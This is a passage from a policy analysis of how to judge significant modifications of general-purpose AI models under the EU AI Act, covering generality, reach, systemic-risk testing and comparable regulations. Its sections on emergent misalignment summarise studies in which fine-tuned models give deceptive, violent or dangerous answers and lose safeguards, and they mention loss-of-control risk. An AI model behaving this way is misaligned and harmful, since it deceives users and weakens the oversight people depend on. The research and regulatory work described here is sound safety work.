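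Suppose an original model solves 90% of the tasks at every difficulty up to 4 and none above. Its capability is 3.6, its spread is √(14.4 − 12.96) = 1.2, and its generality is about 0.83. A company then trains it for one profession. It now solves only the tasks that suit the profession, which are 60% of those at every difficulty up to 6 and none above. Its capability, the area under the curve, is still 3.6, so a tester who measured only that would find no change. But its spread has risen to √(21.6 − 12.96) ≈ 2.9, and its generality has fallen to about 0.34.

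Real systems show the same pattern. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 48 people and 12 computer programs puzzles in which they had to find the next or a missing letter in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and missed simple ones that followed other patterns. In a maze test with 496 participants, capability and a normalised version of generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03), but in an image-recognition test the correlation was 0.92. So a tester cannot assume that measuring one will reveal a change in the other. These experiments compared people, animals and programs with one another, which is easier than detecting a small difference between two versions of one model.

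Generality alone can miss a significant change. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an earlier paper with a different formula, gives the example of one system that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another that is perfect only up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality under either that formula or the 2021 one, so a modification that turned the weaker system into the stronger one would not change its generality. A tester should therefore report capability as well, and compare spreads rather than generality values, because subtracting one infinite value from another is meaningless.

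The result also depends on how the tester defines difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general program was a type of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine under another. For language models, the tester could measure difficulty by the share of people who fail a task or by the task's highest demand level, but has to use the same measure for both models. Even then, the curve, like a capability profile, might not change if a model lost its knowledge of chemistry and gained an equal command of law.

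*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes the stronger claim that evaluation needs generality to be coherent, because an average score changes with the choice of tasks. This is a good reason to sort tasks by difficulty but a weaker reason to use the spread, since the area under the curve also doesn't depend on how many tasks there are at each difficulty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires competence in a wide range of tasks, so the number of strong abilities fits it better than evenness does. A high spread is most useful as a warning that the model has begun to fail at tasks a user would expect it to manage.

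### Counting users and uses

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model as carrying systemic risk. Several of the criteria concern the range of tasks or the size of the market:

- the types of input and output, such as text to text or text to image;
- the number of tasks the model can do without further training, and its ability to learn new ones;
- a high impact on the internal market because of the model's reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
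- the number of registered end-users.

A tester can check the types of input and output and the number of tasks on the model itself, but the two user counts measure the market. *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risks* (Musch, Borrelli and Kerrigan, 2024), a consultancy's guide, also treats market impact as a separate factor. None of these criteria was written for section 3.2, but they show what the legislators considered besides compute.

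*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot, but not those who only read an article it wrote. Each company that offers the model would report every month how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests, and the authority would add up these counts.

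Suppose one company reports 400,000 users of a chat service and another reports 3,000 customers who reach the same model through an API. One of those customers runs an app with 250,000 users. The total is 653,000 if the app's operator also reports its users and 403,000 if it does not. Röttger and colleagues accept that adding these reports would count a few people twice, but consider this less serious than missing everyone who uses the model through apps built on an API.

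They reject easier sources of data, such as downloads and online mentions, because these show that a model is popular but not how many people use it in a given month or how many of them are in the EU. They also reject surveys because most people do not know which model they are using, let alone which version. A person may know that they use ChatGPT, but the duties apply to a specific model, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

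Reach is still a poor measure of generality, because it counts how many people use a model and not what they use it for. A model that ten million people use only to correct their spelling has far more reach than one that 5,000 people use for a hundred different tasks. Röttger and colleagues assume that the authority knows nothing about the content of the conversations. They study reach because they are concerned with systemic risk, where a bias that hardly matters in one conversation can influence public opinion when millions of people encounter it.

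Data on the content of conversations comes closer to measuring variety. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published breakdowns of what people ask their chatbots to do. A tester can use such a breakdown to calculate an effective number of uses by squaring each use's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If people use an original model 40% for writing, 30% for programming, 20% for looking things up and 10% for translation, the effective number is 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3. If 90% of a modified model's requests are about contracts and 10% are about other things, the effective number is 1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2.

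This apparent narrowing depends on the categories. If the tester divides the contract work equally into drafting, checking and summarising, the effective number for the modified model rises to about 3.6, more than for the original. Both models would need the same categories, fixed before anyone looked at the data. Even then, a breakdown of what people asked for doesn't show how well the model did it. The breakdown may also cover a product that switches between several models, in which case nobody can attribute a shift in use to one of them.

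### Four hard cases

Adding speech to a text model changes nothing under Burden and colleagues' rule, because competence in one type of input and output is enough. That seems right if the model only reads out answers it could already write, though its range of use can still grow considerably, for example among people who cannot read a screen while working. Adding images, by contrast, lets the model do tasks it could not do before, such as finding a crack in a photograph of a bridge. None of the four domains covers vision, so the tester would have to add visual processing from the longer list. Connecting a separate speech or image model would change the system but not the model.

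Counting domains also misses the addition of new languages. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in all four domains in 5 languages, and a modification raises the number of languages to 24. The count of domains stays at four, although the number of combinations of domain and language rises from 20 to 96. Summarising a contract in Estonian is arguably the same task as summarising it in English, so the number of distinct tasks has hardly grown. But an Estonian law office can now use the model for work in Estonian that it couldn't do before. It would be sensible to record this as a change in range of use and to report the levels for each language, so that a regulator can decide how much weight to give it.

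The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. If a company extends it from 8,000 to a million tokens, the model can now compare all the documents in a court case, but its results on short test questions may stay the same, so a tester would notice the change only by including long tasks. If the model can find a date in a long file but cannot reason about what it has read, it has mostly improved at attention and search. If it can do everything with long texts that it could do with short ones, many new tasks have become possible, but the number of domains in which it passes would still not change if the original model already passed in all four.

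A company can narrow a model to legal work by telling an unchanged model to answer only legal questions, by fine-tuning it on law without harming its other abilities, or by training it until those abilities deteriorate. Usage data would look much the same in all three cases, because the customers are lawyers. Only tests outside law can show that the model has become less general in the third case but not in the first two. So selling a model only to lawyers does not show that it is no longer general-purpose.

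### Declaring the uses before release

The strongest reason not to judge a modification by its use is that use depends on much besides the model. If a company halves the price, changes the licence to allow commercial use or installs the model on every phone it sells, the number and variety of users can rise sharply while the weights stay the same. A better model may gain no users because a competitor's product is already built into office software. Röttger and colleagues want to reassess reach every month because it can rise and fall, but it would make little sense for a company to become the provider of a new model in March and stop being one in June.

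A modifier can also measure use only after release, when its documentation should already be complete. On the day of its release, a modified model has no users, while the original may have millions. Röttger and colleagues found very little public information about how many people use particular models, and even less about users in the EU, so a modifier would often also lack a baseline for the original model.

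One possible reply is that the modifier can declare its expected uses in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have no "intended purpose" of the kind the Act requires for high-risk systems. But a downstream modifier usually has a purpose, since it paid for the training. The law-office firm could list the tasks, languages, types of input and kinds of customer it expects. A tester could run the original and modified models on the listed tasks before release. If both can do them equally well, any new use comes from marketing or distribution, but if only the modified model can do them, the modification has widened the range of use, regardless of price.

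This makes the judgement possible in time, but the modifier writes the list and has an incentive to keep it short. A firm could declare only contract review and leave out the medical questions its model has also learned to answer. The regulator could compare the list with actual use after six months, but if the firm has released the weights publicly, nobody sees all the uses. If customers have found an important undeclared use by then, the Commission would still have to decide whether the firm was a provider from the first day, becomes one now, or is not responsible for a use it did not foresee.

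## Measuring a change in systemic risk

A tester cannot mark both models against correct answers for systemic risk, as in a capability test, because systemic risk concerns harm that might occur once many people use a model, some of them with bad intentions. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, the risk's effect on the EU market can come from the model's reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

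A model needs high-impact capabilities to pose a systemic risk, but the size of the risk also depends on the model's propensities, its safeguards and how its provider releases it. If a modified model helps with a cyberattack that the original refused to help with, it is more dangerous, even if the two models have identical capability scores.

These components do not add up like the levels in a capability profile. Weak safeguards matter little in a model without dangerous skills and a great deal in a model with many. A tester should therefore report each component separately, in five steps:

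1. choose the risk areas;
2. test both models for dangerous capabilities;
3. test both for harmful propensities;
4. check whether the safeguards still work;
5. consider who can use the modified model, and how.

### Choosing the risk areas

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, takes from its third draft four risks that providers of systemic-risk models must always assess:

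- cyber offence: the model helps people carry out large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier;
- harmful manipulation: the model distorts people's behaviour on a large scale, particularly over long conversations;
- loss of control: people can no longer oversee or control a model that acts autonomously.

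Testing all four thoroughly is expensive. Vanschoren suggests giving every model cheap capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models above a minimum capability, or meant for high-risk uses, would go on to the expensive tests. A modifier can adopt this approach, but has to filter by the modified model's level of capability rather than by how much that level changed. Weakening only the safeguards of a very capable model leaves its capabilities unchanged, so a filter based on the change would exempt the model from the tests it most needs.

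### Testing dangerous capabilities

The available tests vary in quality by area. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity the most mature, with test sets such as Meta's CyberSecEval, which builds on industry standards. For CBRN risks, several groups are developing tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Tests of manipulation are at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money, and the result is only weak evidence of whether the model could persuade a person.

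For loss of control, Vanschoren points to the time horizon developed by the research organisation METR. This is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. If a modification raises it from one hour to four, the model can do more without supervision. But the time horizon measures only capability, and the risk also depends on whether the model would act against its operator's wishes.

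Refusals can distort the comparison. If the original model refuses to answer 40 of 100 questions on a dangerous subject and the modified model answers them all, the modified model's score may rise even though its capabilities have not improved. The tester should count refusals separately and compare the two models' accuracy on the questions both answered. Ideally, the original provider would also supply results for a version of the original model without safeguards, since these show which capabilities were present before the modification.

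Even a clean result does not show whether correct answers help anyone do harm in practice. The most direct way to test this is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. In 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. That is large for a laboratory study, but it is precise enough to measure only large effects. If the participants are divided into two equal groups and about half of each group succeeds, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is roughly 16 percentage points either way. If only a tenth of each group succeeds, the margin is still nearly 10 points.

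Judging a modification this way would be harder still, because both groups would have a model and the difference between them would probably be smaller. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the original model and 15% with the modified one. A tester would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. No modifier could repeat such a trial for every new version. Uplift studies are more useful for checking whether the cheaper benchmarks predict results in real laboratories, so that testers know how much weight to give a change in a benchmark score.

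### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety benchmark usually consists of prompts that invite a harmful response and rules for deciding whether the model gave one. It measures how a model responds to harmful requests, which a capability score cannot show. Vanschoren calls such benchmarks a "propensity filter" and recommends that regulators use them alongside capability tests when they classify models. Regulators could then single out a model for high capabilities, harmful tendencies or a combination of the two.

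AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some of its prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. Many models fail on more than 10% of its prompts, so their scores have room to rise or fall. But its hazards do not match the Act's well, so a modified model could produce much more toxic text without any change in systemic risk. Vanschoren notes that safety research has traditionally concentrated on harmful content, such as biased or toxic text, while the Code of Practice is more concerned with misuse and security.

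The tests themselves also have weaknesses. A survey cited by Vanschoren lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover one narrow aspect, and many contain questions that were written by language models and can be unreliable. Fixed prompts also cannot cover every harmful use. Vanschoren therefore wants experts to red-team the models as well and to update the benchmarks regularly, perhaps every six months. To assess a modification, the experts would have to spend the same effort on the original and modified models, because the one they attacked for longer would otherwise look worse.

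### Broad changes from narrow training

Testing only the propensities related to the training data is hard to justify, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly. A version trained on secure code did not behave like this.

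The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the better estimate of how a model behaves in general.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, using different random seeds, and had another model score its completions of 240 neutral sentences from 0 to 10. Comparing the insecure and secure versions separates the effect of the insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so in both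 runs, and another three did in one run. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 2.06 points worse with one seed, which was statistically significant, but 0.99 points worse with the other, which was not. Because the same training recipe can produce different results, a modifier has to test the version it is going to release.

EMERGE, the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the before-and-after test that a modifier would need. It compares an original and a fine-tuned model on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. It excludes items on the subject of the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. For 12 of their 13 training sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good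 answers. They measured ordinary capabilities separately, to avoid mistaking a model that has become worse at everything for a malicious one.

They express each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If the original model shows a behaviour in 10% of its answers and the modified model in 28%, Δ is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. If the rate rises from 60% to 78%, Δ is 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45. The same 18-point increase gives a larger Δ when the original rate is higher, which matters for deception because the original models already showed it in 46% to 70% of cases. A regulator should ask for the two rates as well as Δ.

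Across eight models, the average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's result may reflect the training method more than the model's resistance, because the adapters Domingues and colleagues used left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral's result is also uncertain, since the model lost almost 7 percentage points on the capability tests. CBRN risk changed least, with no model's average above 0.176. A model counts as aligned on this behaviour if it refuses or answers safely, so the figure measures willingness to help rather than knowledge.

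The most useful finding for a regulator is that a single misalignment rate does not show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues also asked each of their 104 fine-tuned models the original eight questions. The misalignment rates correlated with the overall size of the change (0.84), but among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, yet their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. A modifier that relied on a short list of questions could therefore report no change when there was one.

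### How far the evidence on propensities goes

The studies disagree about which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their most affected model has 14 billion. The disagreement may arise partly because insecure code affects small models less than other bad data does, which would fit the zero that Domingues and colleagues recorded. But this cannot fully explain it, because Schreiber and Goldstein found an even closer link with size when they trained on medical data. Model size is therefore not yet a sound basis for exempting a modification from testing.

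A good result for the original model also does not carry over to the modified one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose developers had varied their early training material, partly to make them behave better. All four, including those that had behaved well before, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful data sets.

However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data and may partly be an artefact of the data and the evaluation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases, they could have avoided it by stopping earlier, with at least 90% of the intended skill already learned. Both findings suggest that a careful modifier can often prevent the problem, but the modifier still needs to test the result to know that it stopped early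 enough.

A test can also find no misalignment in a model that still has some. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods of preventing misalignment. The methods reduced it, but some bad behaviour remained and appeared only in certain contexts, which could be harmless in themselves. If a modifier has used such a method, whoever tests the model should vary the context and include contexts that match the style and subject matter of the training data.

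The experiments establish that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but they are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in business. Most of the training sets were deliberately bad, and the control models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers hardly changed. A model that a firm trains on accurate contracts is more like these controls, though Schreiber and Goldstein saw some deterioration even after training on secure code. Language models also did most of the scoring, and when Schreiber and Goldstein had two of them mark the same 100 answers, the two agreed only moderately.

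### Checking the safeguards

According to Williams and colleagues, further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the modifier doesn't intend to remove them. The basic check is to send the original and modified models the same harmful requests and compare the shares they refuse. The tester should also include harmless requests on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

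Counting refusals is not enough to measure a change in risk. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the average refusal rate of Ministral-3-14B fell by only 6 percentage points, while its Δ for dangerous content was 0.64. A model can respond safely without refusing, for instance by explaining why a plan is dangerous, and after the modification it may answer the same request with harmful advice. Neither response is a refusal, so the tester has to judge the content of the answers.

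This evidence is fairly strong for the kinds of request in the test set but weak for determined attackers who try something new. A large fall in the rate of safe responses is therefore good evidence that risk has risen, but an unchanged rate does not prove that risk has stayed the same.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer who intentionally or knowingly makes a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards should have legal obligations, regardless of any change in its capabilities. The "knowingly" condition would exempt developers who damage safeguards by accident, but it would also give developers an incentive not to check for damage. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model to run a basic test.

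### Access and reach

The consequences of losing the same safeguards depend on how the modified model is released and how wide its reach is. If a company offers the model only through an API, it can add filters, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. If it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back.

Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, the modification itself must lead to the change in systemic risk. A company that releases an unaltered model to more people therefore does not meet the test, even if the risk grows. Access is better used to judge how much the other findings matter. A moderate fall in safe responses might be tolerable in a model that 50 vetted laboratories use but significant in one that anybody can download.

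There is little evidence from actual harm to help set these weights. Williams and colleagues describe verifiable cases of a downstream modification causing concrete harm as "surprisingly scarce", possibly because causation is hard to prove.

### Whether the original risk assessment covered the modification

Because each of these measurements is so uncertain, a regulator might look for a way to avoid comparing total risk before and after a modification. One starting point is the European Commission's argument that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third criterion changes the risk. If that is why the modifier has to take over, the decision should depend on what the original provider could foresee, and compute is only a rough guide to that.

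Foreseeability is not a very good guide. A provider can predict the effect of adding much more familiar text fairly well, but it may be unable to predict the effect of a small set of unpublished laboratory protocols. Foreseeability is also a matter of degree. Since 2025, any provider has been able to know that narrow training might cause broad misalignment, but it cannot know whether a particular customer's training will, because outcomes differ between random seeds.

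The effects of a modification may become easier to predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations of original models, the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads a prompt, to predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. If this also works for ordinary commercial training, providers will be able to foresee more effects, and a criterion based on foreseeability will adjust as the science improves, unlike a threshold set at a fixed share of compute.

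However, it is hard to prove what a provider could have foreseen, so a more practical criterion is whether its risk assessment covered the modification. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar criterion based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A downstream developer would have obligations only if the conditions of the original safety case no longer held for its modified model. They also propose that original developers build in "buffers" for likely modifications and state at what point a modification would exceed them. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly consider letting a provider anticipate certain kinds and amounts of alteration, with measures that keep the model compliant afterwards.

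In practice, the original provider could fine-tune its model in several typical ways, test the results and state what training it has covered, for example up to a billion tokens of text without CBRN material. It would also state the worst test results it still considers acceptable, such as safe responses to 95% of harmful requests. The original assessment would cover a modified model if its training fell within that description and it did at least as well as the stated results. If the firm that trains on contracts used 200 million tokens and measured 97%, the original assessment would still hold. If it measured 80%, the modification would not be covered, even though the training fell within the description.

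The second condition is essential because nobody can yet limit the effect of fine-tuning in advance, as Pacchiardi and colleagues found. Testing the result is still much easier than measuring total risk, because the modifier only has to check a few stated limits.

The criterion has drawbacks. A provider could describe the covered modifications very narrowly to pass responsibility to its customers, or very broadly to attract them, so a regulator would have to review the description. The provider may also not want to publish details of its risk assessment. The Act does not require a risk assessment for original models without systemic risk, so there may be none to consult. A modifier that made such a model dangerous would still need the direct tests.

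### Contesting a classification under Article 52(2)

The Act already has a procedure for weighing evidence about capabilities against a compute figure. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, and under Article 52(2) it may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A downstream modifier whose modification of a systemic-risk model meets the one-third criterion can make the same argument, because the Commission treats meeting that criterion as a reason to notify too.

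The provider must present what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. Forecasts are necessary because the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The Commission strongly advises adding other information, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques, the expected use of tools and the length of text the model can process. The Commission considers this evidence together with the compute, including how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question.

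A modifier can use benchmarks to rebut a presumption based on compute, but only by showing that the model is not among the most advanced at the time. That standard rises as new models appear. A company that retrains a two-year-old systemic-risk model with half the original compute might show that the result is now far behind the leading models and escape the systemic-risk duties, even if the retraining changed the model a great deal. A company that hardly changed a leading model could not escape them this way, because the model would still be a leading one. Either company would still have the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider, unless it could show that its change was not significant.

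The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument under this procedure. In its view, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing, however well it mitigates them. Safeguards are nevertheless relevant to whether a modification has changed systemic risk, so weakening them can count. Classification depends only on whether a model belongs to the most capable group, while Section 3.2 concerns how much the risk has changed. The Act requires providers of these models to mitigate risk because mitigation affects that risk.

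The provider's duties continue during the procedure until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

The Commission can also use evidence about capabilities against a provider, by designating a model as carrying systemic risk regardless of its training compute. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Annex XIII criteria for designation include benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, as Vanschoren points out. After six months, the provider may request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission has set out neither procedure for section 3.2, but it could borrow both. It could let a modifier that used more than a third of the original compute submit before-and-after results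 to show that little had changed. It could also examine, on its own initiative, the low-compute modifications that no company has a reason to report.

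## Tests of significant change in other rules

Regulators of machinery, medical devices and software already have to decide when an altered product needs a new assessment, and they do so without measuring compute. Lawmakers and AI developers have since written similar tests for AI. Some of these tests determine whether a second company becomes responsible for a product, as the Commission's significant-change test does. Others determine only when a company must assess or report on its own product again. Vague wording does less harm in this second group, because a company in doubt can repeat the assessment and no duties pass to anyone else.

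### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate test for changes to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affects compliance or modifies the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. A third party that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system.

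CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as retraining the system on the past year's applications, replacing the general-purpose model inside it or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist. Lowering the cut-off takes no training compute, but it can change who gets an interview.

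Whoever makes a change must first judge whether it is significant. Notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products) may then carry out the new assessment, and national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. Whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on how broadly the provider described the system at the start. A provider that included yearly retraining in the initial assessment can retrain without a new assessment, while a competitor that left it out may need one for the same change.

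The test has not yet been tried on AI, because the EU has postponed compliance with the high-risk requirements to late 2027 or 2028. CERRE wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count, and performance thresholds where feasible. It also warns against reading the test so broadly that companies stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, gave CERRE support and input for the project. The concern is still reasonable for software that changes every few weeks.

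### The Blue Guide's test for altered products

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product law. The Commission explains that law in its Blue Guide of 2022, which, by CERRE's account, treats an altered product as a new one if it meets three criteria:

1. its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased;
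3. someone makes the altered product available or puts it into service.

The new product needs a full conformity assessment, but the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects the alteration did not affect. Under the Blue Guide's parallel test for software, updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

A change in performance is therefore not enough unless the hazard also changes or the risk increases. If this test were applied to general-purpose models, it would exclude many modifications that make a model better at harmless work. It would also be narrower than the Commission's test for these models, under which a significant change in capabilities is enough on its own.

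The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines a substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidance on the law lists questions to consider about a software update, including whether the update makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. CERRE considers this method more useful for AI than the law's thresholds, which concern only cybersecurity. An engineer can use the list to decide what to look for, but someone still has to judge how much additional risk is too much.

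### Why the test does not carry over to models

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered applying the test for high-risk systems to general-purpose models and concluded that it "does not directly translate", partly because these models have no intended purpose. They also found that checking compliance is uninformative, because it only identifies modifications after which the model breaks the rules. A company could transform an ordinary general-purpose model and still comply by updating its documentation.

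CERRE sees a related problem with chat assistants and other general-purpose systems, which have no assessed baseline for comparison because nobody carried out an initial conformity assessment that defined their purpose. If a company builds a CV-ranking tool on such an assistant, the new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes nothing technical. The position is unclear if personnel staff merely use the assistant to summarise CVs.

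The lack of a baseline is a smaller obstacle than the lack of an intended purpose. A modifier can create a baseline by testing the original model, and if that model has systemic risk, its provider must already have assessed the risks. But without an intended purpose, someone still has to choose which abilities and risks to compare.

### Changes approved in advance

A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), this includes changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

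The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this approach for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the FDA can authorise certain future changes together with the device. In its 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

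Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain a tumour-detection program so that it also works with a new type of scanner. The plan requires the retrained program to find at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images and to clear at least 90% of the healthy patients (both figures are invented). If the program meets both requirements, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it finds only 92% of the tumours, the plan does not cover the release, even if the retraining barely changed the weights.

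Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the effects of fine-tuning can be limited in advance, and they have the same doubt about most methods of unlearning. This is a strong objection to a promise that a certain amount of training will be harmless, but a weaker one to the FDA's approach, because the manufacturer tests the device after changing it and before releasing it.

The approach is still harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The tumour program has one task, and two percentages describe most of what matters about it. A general-purpose model could pass every test in its plan yet have changed on a subject nobody thought to test, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

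Even in medicine, a change made within an approved plan can affect systems that the plan doesn't cover. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The provider of the first system retrains it within an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores with a different distribution from those used to validate it, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A product that a company builds on a general-purpose model could be affected in the same way when the model is modified.

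### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

For models with systemic risk, the EU already has a test based on the model's behaviour. Providers that have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice (2025) give the AI Office a model report, which contains their risk assessment and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons have been materially undermined. The chapter gives several examples:

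- the model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when the model answers;
- the way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed materially;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, or much better methods have become available.

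If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. The fixed interval helps catch a series of small updates that would not individually have triggered a new report. CERRE suggests a similar periodic check for high-risk systems, but notes that this would add work.

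The chapter also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already gone through the full process. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, likely to increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the provider can, for example, do without independent external evaluators.

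Suppose the reference model scores 62% on a biology benchmark and 48% on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the modified model scores 61% and 55%. The modified model may qualify as similar to the reference model in biological risk but probably not in cyber risk, whether the provider used 1% or 40% of the original compute. Training compute matters only as one possible way to schedule lighter tests during development.

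This is the closest precedent for judging a modification directly, but it is meant to show that risk has not increased, so a modified model that had lost half its languages could easily qualify. The provider also needs to know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards. The chapter assumes that providers have this knowledge of their own models, but a downstream modifier that works through an API rarely would.

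### "Substantially modified" in US state laws

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foundation models are broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). Large developers (those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

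None of the three laws defines "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the developer must do so "in detail". The wording in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is almost the same as California's. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what criterion they use.

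The official summary of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions an existing law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about training data and also applies to substantial modifications. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning, so California's legislators already had a definition available. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a material change, but it is based on what the model does.

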